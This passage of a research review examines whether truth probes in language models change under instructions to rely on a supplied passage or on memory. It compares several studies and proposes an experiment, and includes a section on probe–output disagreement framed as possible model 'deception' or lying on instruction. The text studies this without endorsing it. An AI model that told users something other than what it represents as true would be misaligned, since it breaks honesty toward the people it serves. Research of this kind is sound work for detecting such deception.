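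On most other datasets, relevant and irrelevant text differed mainly in how they changed the vector's angle in the two larger models, and its length in the two smaller ones. With political claims, for example, a relevant passage turned Llama's vector 12 to 14 degrees more than irrelevant text did. In SmolLM3 the angles hardly differed, but the relative magnitude was 0.11 to 0.23 higher with the relevant passage. Dense legal text often produced no clear difference in either measure. Four models from four families are too few to show that size explains the difference between the larger and smaller models.

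A more basic problem is that neither measure depends on which claims are true. Let d be the model's activation when told to support a claim minus its activation when told to refute it. With or without the passage, v = d for a true claim and v = −d for a false one. The minus signs cancel in the angle and don't affect the lengths, so both measures would be the same if every truth label in the dataset were wrong. They measure how a passage changes the difference between preparing to agree and preparing to disagree. That difference may include something about truth, but a turn of 20 degrees doesn't show that the model has begun to represent a false claim as true.

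Adarsh and colleagues also kept only claims for which the model obeyed the instruction in all four prompts. Llama obeyed for 51% of the claims with contradicting passages and 41% of those with agreeing ones, so the two remaining sets contain partly different claims. The four models may never have learned some of the facts, because ConflictQA was built around larger models. Changes in angle were only weakly related to changes in output probabilities, and the relation for magnitude varied by dataset.

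### What a probe trained on bare facts picks up

To compare instructions, an experimenter needs a probe whose score has a clear meaning when a passage is present. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on bare factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B, then applied them to three tasks with supplied text. Two were question-answering tasks with supporting passages, where they paired each question with a right and a wrong answer. The third paired news articles with accurate and hallucinated summaries. The probes generally did better than chance on all three tasks, and usually improved when the prompt listed the possible answers or included solved examples.

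The question-answering results can't show whether the probes detected agreement with the passage or with world knowledge, because the passages generally supported correct answers. The summaries are more informative, since a model is less likely to have learned the details of a particular news story, and detecting an error would then require the article. But the accurate and hallucinated summaries came from different collections, so the probes could also have detected differences in writing style.

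Bao and colleagues also tested prompts containing false text about other facts. They put five solved multiple-choice questions before each test question, with either all five answered correctly or the last three answered wrongly. The probes did almost equally well in both cases. Wrong answers to other questions seem to have little effect on a truth score, unlike a premise about the same subject. A passage about Rome should therefore affect the score for the Eiffel Tower much more than the score for Madrid, but these results can't predict whether it would reverse the Eiffel Tower score.

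### Crossing passages with instructions

To isolate the effect of the instruction, an experimenter can pair every source instruction with both the relevant passage and an unrelated passage of the same length, then compare the relevant passage's effect across instructions. An unrelated passage is a better baseline than no passage because even random letters changed the scores substantially in Llama-2, and because "Only listen to the context" has nothing to refer to when there is no passage. The condition without a source instruction should have an irrelevant sentence in its place, because wording can rotate a truth direction even without a passage, as Poulis and colleagues found with questions about correctness.

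Let m(i, c) be the margin under instruction i with text c, the score of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" minus the score of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Let U be the unrelated passage, R the passage that places the tower in Rome, and 0 the prompt without a source instruction. The effect of the passage under instruction i is

P(i) = m(i, R) − m(i, U),

and the effect of the instruction is the difference between two such differences:

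I(i) = P(i) − P(0).

The scores in this table are invented.

| Instruction | Unrelated passage: Paris, Rome | Margin | Rome passage: Paris, Rome | Margin | Passage effect P | Instruction effect I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4, −4 | 8 | −1, +1 | −2 | −10 | – |
| Passage instruction | +2, −5 | 7 | −4, +1 | −5 | −12 | −2 |
| Own-knowledge instruction | +3, −6 | 9 | +1, −2 | 3 | −6 | +4 |
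| Opinion framing | +3, −4 | 7 | +2, −3 | 5 | −2 | +8 |

Under the passage instruction, the margin with the Rome passage is −5, which is 13 points lower than with a plain question and an unrelated passage. The Rome passage accounts for 10 of those points even without the instruction, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to the instruction. Another point comes from the instruction's general effect, which also appears with the unrelated passage, and the other 2 come from the instruction making the Rome passage more influential.

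With the own-knowledge instruction, Paris is back on the true side and Rome is back on the false side, and the model would presumably answer "Paris", but the instruction has undone only 40% of the shift caused by the Rome passage. The passage lowers the margin by 10 points without the instruction, from 8 to −2, and by 6 points with it, from 9 to 3. Comparing only the two margins with the Rome passage, −2 and 3, would suggest an instruction effect of 5 points instead of 4, because it would include the 1 point by which the instruction widens the margin even when the passage is unrelated.

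If the margin under the own-knowledge instruction were −1 instead of 3, the passage effect would be −10 and the instruction effect zero. The model might still answer "Paris" even though its truth score was higher for Rome. The selection view would be right about the instruction, although the passage had changed the representation. A reversed truth score under a source instruction is therefore not enough to refute that view.

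The measured effect of the instruction depends on the scale. In the table, the passage raises the score for Rome from −4 to +1 without an instruction and from −6 to −2 under the own-knowledge instruction, so the instruction removes 1 point out of 5, or 20%. The function σ converts these scores to probabilities, which rise from 0.02 to 0.73 without the instruction and from 0.002 to 0.12 with it. On that scale the instruction seems to remove 84% of the passage's effect, mostly because the same change in score changes a probability less when it is near zero. An experimenter should choose the scale in advance, and a claim that an instruction undoes "most" of a passage's effect means little unless the scale is stated.

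The same transferred probe must also score every cell, because scores from eight separately fitted probes have no common unit. When Jayabahu varied the wording of a system prompt in fourteen ways, refitted probes gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Much of the apparent effect of wording came from refitting. Refitted probes are still useful as a separate check.

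A difference of differences is noisier than a single score. Its standard error is twice that of each of the four averages it combines, if their errors are independent and equal in size. Using the same questions in every cell should reduce the noise, because differences between questions then largely cancel out. Statements about Madrid provide another check. If an instruction seems to change the Rome passage's effect on them as much as its effect on statements about the Eiffel Tower, the cause is something other than the contradiction.

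Schouten and colleagues tested most of the conditions without a source instruction, but their premises rarely contradicted a model's memory. The experiments on the intent subspace varied both the passage and the instruction, but measured only the models' answers.

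## How the choice of probe decides the answer

Truth scores hardly moved when Llama played the role of Darwin, but they reversed after Gemma had apparently gone along with talk of chakras throughout a conversation. Perhaps a conversation changes a model more than a role does, but the experimenters also read different tokens and layers, and they didn't all train their probes on the same labels. Any of these choices can make a change appear where there is none or hide a real one.

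### Four studies compared

The role-play experiments come from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Long and colleagues ordered models to lie, and Poulis and colleagues asked whether a statement was correct. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite-day and chakra experiments in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

| | Role-play | Order to lie | Question about correctness | Conversation |
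|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | Long and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
| Token read | End of the statement | Last token before "True" or "False" | Last token of the prompt, usually the colon after "Answer" | The answer itself, "Yes" or "No" |
| Layers | 30 and 56 in Llama, 24 in Qwen | All | All | One chosen by accuracy on general questions, with a check across layers |
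| Training labels | Truth in the world | The answer the prompt calls for | Truth in the world | Truth in the world |
| Probe | Transferred for prompts, refitted after fine-tuning | Refitted for each prompt | Both | Transferred |
| Parameters | 70 billion, with a check at 8 billion | 8 and 9 billion | 2 to 9 billion | 27 billion, with checks at 4, 12 and 14 billion |
| Contradicting passage | No | No | No | No |

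### How close the token is to the answer

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by the token that was probed. The role-play probe was applied at the end of the statement and showed little change. Poulis and colleagues also found little change there, but they found a large change in the probe's direction at the colon after "Answer". Lampinen and colleagues probed the answer itself and found reversals. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to prove that the token is responsible. Only Poulis and colleagues compared tokens while keeping the model and statements fixed, and they measured the angle between probes, not whether false statements had begun to score as true.

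A good reason to expect this pattern is that the activation at the last token of the prompt has to contain the planned reply. This is true even though the last token in a chat model is often just a formatting marker, such as the one that opens the model's turn. As in the opposite-day example, a probe trained there on ordinary prompts can therefore learn to detect the reply instead of the truth.

Probing at the answer token partly avoids this problem. Lampinen and colleagues supplied "Yes" in one run and "No" in another. The two runs are identical before that token, so a plan formed earlier can't by itself explain a difference between them. But the activations at that token may still reflect whether the supplied answer matches the one the model was about to give. They also caution that activations before and after the answer play different roles.

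Probing at the end of the statement has the opposite bias. The model doesn't have to reply yet, so it may not have applied the instruction, and a score that is steady there could still change a few tokens later. It may also matter who makes the statement. In the role-play experiments the user makes it, whereas an earlier method by Slocum and colleagues puts it in the model's own turn. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that rescoring with that method did not significantly change the results. The speaker therefore seems to matter little in role-play, but a model told to answer from a passage might treat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" differently as its own answer than as a user's remark.

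Probing a statement that comes before the instruction can't show whether the instruction changes the model's representation of truth, because the instruction can't affect the statement's activation. Scores that agree to the last decimal place under every instruction are a sign that the experimenter has read the wrong token, and they don't support the selection view. All four studies avoid this mistake by putting the instruction, role or conversation before the token they read.

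### What the labels teach the probe

A model that follows the instruction looks unchanged if the probe is trained on the answer the prompt calls for. In the toy model from the opening section, under the own-knowledge instruction, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has the activation (2, −1, 0) and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has (−2, 1, 0). The required answer is "Paris", so subtracting the Rome activation from the Paris activation gives the direction (4, −2, 0).

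The passage instruction makes "Rome" the required answer. If only the required answer changes, the activations are (2, −1, 5) for Paris and (−2, 1, 5) for Rome, and subtracting Paris from Rome gives (−4, 2, 0). If Rome also moves to the true side, the activations are (−2, −1, 5) and (2, 1, 5), and the subtraction gives (4, 2, 0). Both probes predict the required answer perfectly, so their accuracy can't show whether the truth representation stayed the same or reversed.

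Comparing directions gives the wrong answer here. The new direction has a cosine of −1 with the one from the own-knowledge instruction when the representation is unchanged, and 0.6 when Rome and Paris have swapped places. An experimenter who took these for truth directions would conclude that the representation had reversed in the first case and mostly stayed the same in the second.

The model's answer can also differ from the required answer. When Long and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to lie about negated statements, it still answered correctly 44% of the time. An experimenter should therefore record what is true in the world, the required answer and the model's actual answer for every item, and score the same probe against each.

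### Refitted and transferred probes fail differently

Refitting can hide a reversal even when the labels are real-world truth. In the toy case where Rome has moved to the true side, the probe can be refitted on statements about the tower instead of Madrid. "In Paris" is still labelled true, so the new direction is (−2, −1, 5) − (2, 1, 5) = (−4, −2, 0). Scaled to length 1, it gives Paris a score of +2.24 and Rome −2.24, for an AUROC of 1, while the old probe gives −2 and +2, for an AUROC of 0. The reversal shows up in the refitted probe only as a cosine of −0.89 with the old one.

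Something similar happens with real activations. In some early layers, the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain facts ranked negated statements backwards, but probes trained on the negated statements themselves did well. An experimenter who used only the probes trained on negated statements would see no sign of a reversal.

Changing the probe can also affect the score as much as changing the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares the original Llama model with versions fine-tuned on a character, scoring each at layer 30 with both the original probe and a refitted one. Averaged over 30 characters and 14,400 statements, fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.32, and switching to the refitted probe lowered it by 0.40. Because these are raw scores, much of the difference may be a common shift, but a comparison that changed the model and the probe together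 would have mixed the two effects.

A transferred probe can fail through a common shift, as it did in the toy model. The repair is to score statements that the passage doesn't affect under the same prompt, and to use them as the ends of a scale. After the shift, "Madrid is in Spain" scores −1 and "Madrid is in Peru" scores −5. On a scale where the Peru statement is 0 and the Spain statement is 1,

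- Paris scores (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1
- Rome scores (−5 + 5) / 4 = 0

which are also their values before the shift. The repair doesn't work if the instruction moves statements about the tower and statements about Madrid by different amounts for some reason unrelated to truth, such as the tower's name appearing in the passage.

A probe fitted to the original model can also miss a change that a refitted probe detects. After Open Character Training, the longer of the two procedures for training characters, Llama's truth direction in layer 56 had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original. With refitted probes, truths that the character's era would have rejected scored lower than before relative to truths it accepted. The original probe did not confirm this. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This favors the refitted probes, though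 a model can deny germ theory in character without representing it as false. The two kinds of probe agreed on falsehoods that the characters would have believed.

### Choosing the layer

When an experimenter reads only one layer, the rule for choosing that layer can produce part of the result. A common rule picks the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks in different layers for different tasks. Probes from late layers also resembled one another more than they resembled probes from early layers, so comparing an early-layer probe under one prompt with a late-layer probe under another would show a change in the probe's direction even if the instruction had no effect.

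Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on general questions, including ones asked after the conversation. This favors layers in which the representation of general facts survives the conversation, so it may exaggerate how well that representation survives. It doesn't favor layers in which the representation of facts about chakras reverses, and the ordering of conditions was the same in every layer they checked.

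The role-play experiments show that a layer where a probe works well on plain text can be a poor choice for chat. The researchers picked layer 30 over its neighbors because the probe generalized best there across sets of plain statements, but the probe at that layer no longer worked in chat format. How far the truth direction turned also varied by layer. After ordinary fine-tuning on a character, the average cosine between the old and new truth directions was about 0.97 in layer 30 and 0.82 in layer 56, although the two averages cover different numbers of characters.

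### Disagreement without a lie

Even if the experimenter has avoided all these problems, the probe may still favor "Paris" while the model answers "Rome". The selection view can explain this, but probes and answers also disagree without any instruction about sources.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability a model assigned to a statement being true when asked with the probability from a probe on its final layer. Earlier work had found the probes more accurate, and some researchers had concluded that the models lie. Liu and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

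- In confabulation, the model's output is uncertain while the probe is confident.
- In deception, the output and the probe are both confident and contradict each other.
- In heterogeneity, the output is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.

In many cases the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. A well-calibrated method is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. A difference in calibration can look like lying. Suppose the model's output and the probe are both confident and correct on 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the output is close to 50% and gets 20 right, while the probe leans slightly toward the correct answers and gets 28 right. The probe's accuracy is then 88% and the model's is 80%, even though the two never give confident, opposite answers.

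In some cases the probe and the output were more accurate on different questions, and Liu and colleagues raised accuracy further by combining them. If the output gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.4, the average is 0.65, so the combined answer is correct. A model that was concealing what it knew would not produce this pattern, because its output would add no information to the probe's.

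The experiments used only final-layer activations and one prompt template each, and neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so the proportions may be quite different in a current chat model. The distinctions still apply to source instructions. For example, a passage about Rome might leave a model almost undecided, so that "Only listen to the context" moves it from 51% for "Paris" to 51% for "Rome". The answer changes, but the instruction hasn't overridden a confident belief. An experimenter should record the probability the model gives each city, and measure how often the probe and the answer disagree when there is no source instruction.

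The pattern that Liu and colleagues call deception can occur without any intention to deceive. A model that confidently answers "Rome" under the passage instruction, while a probe assigns high confidence to "Paris", fits the definition even though it has done what the user asked.

### An experiment that could separate the three views

None of the four studies in the table combined a contradicting passage with the source instructions. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could do this and readily test the selection view, because Minder and colleagues have already located the intent subspace in that model.

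The experimenter keeps a question only if the model consistently answers it correctly without a passage, across several wordings, so that the model's answer from memory is also the true one. A probe trained without passages must also rank the correct answer above the other candidate on average, because otherwise a later failure would be uninformative.

The prompts pair each fact with three passages of similar length, one that contradicts it, one that agrees with it and one that is unrelated. Each passage appears separately with the passage instruction, the own-knowledge instruction, the opinion framing and an irrelevant sentence in place of an instruction. The own-knowledge instruction must not warn that the passage contains errors. The instruction always comes before the statement that the probe scores, but it comes before the passage in one half of the experiment and after it in the other.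 With two candidate answers, each order needs 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 prompts per fact, or 12,000 prompts for 500 facts.

The experimenter supplies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as the reply in one run and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in the other, and reads every layer at the full stop that ends the reply. The statement is about the tower even when the question is about Bob's opinion. A second reading, at the last token before the reply, shows how much of any change reflects the planned answer. The two runs are still identical at that token, so for this reading the experimenter has to put the candidate statement in the user's turn and ask whether it is correct.

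The experimenter trains a transferred probe on neutral prompts with no passage and uses it to score every prompt. Under each instruction, the experimenter also trains two refitted probes, one on truth in the world and one on truth according to the passage, and tests them on facts they were not trained on. Passages that agree with the facts and passages that contradict them appear equally often in the refitted probes' training data, so a probe that tracks only truth in the world is right about the passage half the time, which is no better than guessing. The experimenter reports each refitted probe's AUROC and its signed cosine with the transferred probe.

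In a final set of prompts, the irrelevant sentence stays in place and the experimenter sets the intent subspace to its passage value or its memory value. The wording is the same in both conditions, so any change in truth scores must come from the switch. This edit takes effect after layer 16, so it can only affect later layers, at the edited token and the tokens after it. The experimenter therefore edits the last token before the reply, supplies each candidate answer and reads the truth score at the full stop from layer 17 onwards. Edits of the same size along random directions serve as a control.

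The main measure is the instruction effect from the previous section, which is how much an instruction changes the passage's influence on the margin between Paris and Rome. 500 facts are enough to detect quite small effects. If the instruction effect varied between facts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of its average would be 4 / √500, or about 0.18 points.

### What each view predicts

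The table gives the results that each view predicts for contradicting passages.

| Measurement | Selection | Representation changes | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe | The passage has the same effect under every instruction | The passage instruction strengthens the passage's effect, or the own-knowledge instruction weakens it | Depends on which kind of truth the neutral training data taught the probe |
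| Refitted probe, truth in the world | Accurate, with the same direction throughout | Turned, reversed or no longer accurate | Accurate under every instruction in at least some layers |
| Refitted probe, truth according to the passage | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Accurate under every instruction, including the own-knowledge instruction |
| Edit to the intent subspace | The answer changes but the truth scores don't | The truth scores change along with the answer | The answer changes and both refitted probes stay accurate |

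The selection view would be hard to defend if the own-knowledge instruction moved Paris back to the true side at the statement's full stop and setting the intent subspace to memory did the same. If the instruction moved the scores but the edit changed only the answer, the instruction's wording would be affecting the truth representation by some route other than the choice of source. The selection view would then still describe the switch correctly, but it would miss this other effect of instructions.

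Selection and coexistence could both be right, and the probe for truth according to the passage tests whether they are. If the model never works out the passage's answer when told to ignore the passage, this probe should fail under the own-knowledge instruction, while the probe for truth in the world stays accurate. That result would support selection without coexistence. If both probes work under every instruction, the model represents both kinds of truth and the instruction determines which one it uses.

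The opinion framing helps rule out the most likely false positive, a probe that tracks the expected answer. If the transferred probe's score for Rome rises as much under the opinion framing as under the passage instruction, the probe is probably tracking the expected answer. A rise under the passage instruction alone would be much better evidence that an instruction about sources can change what the model represents as true.
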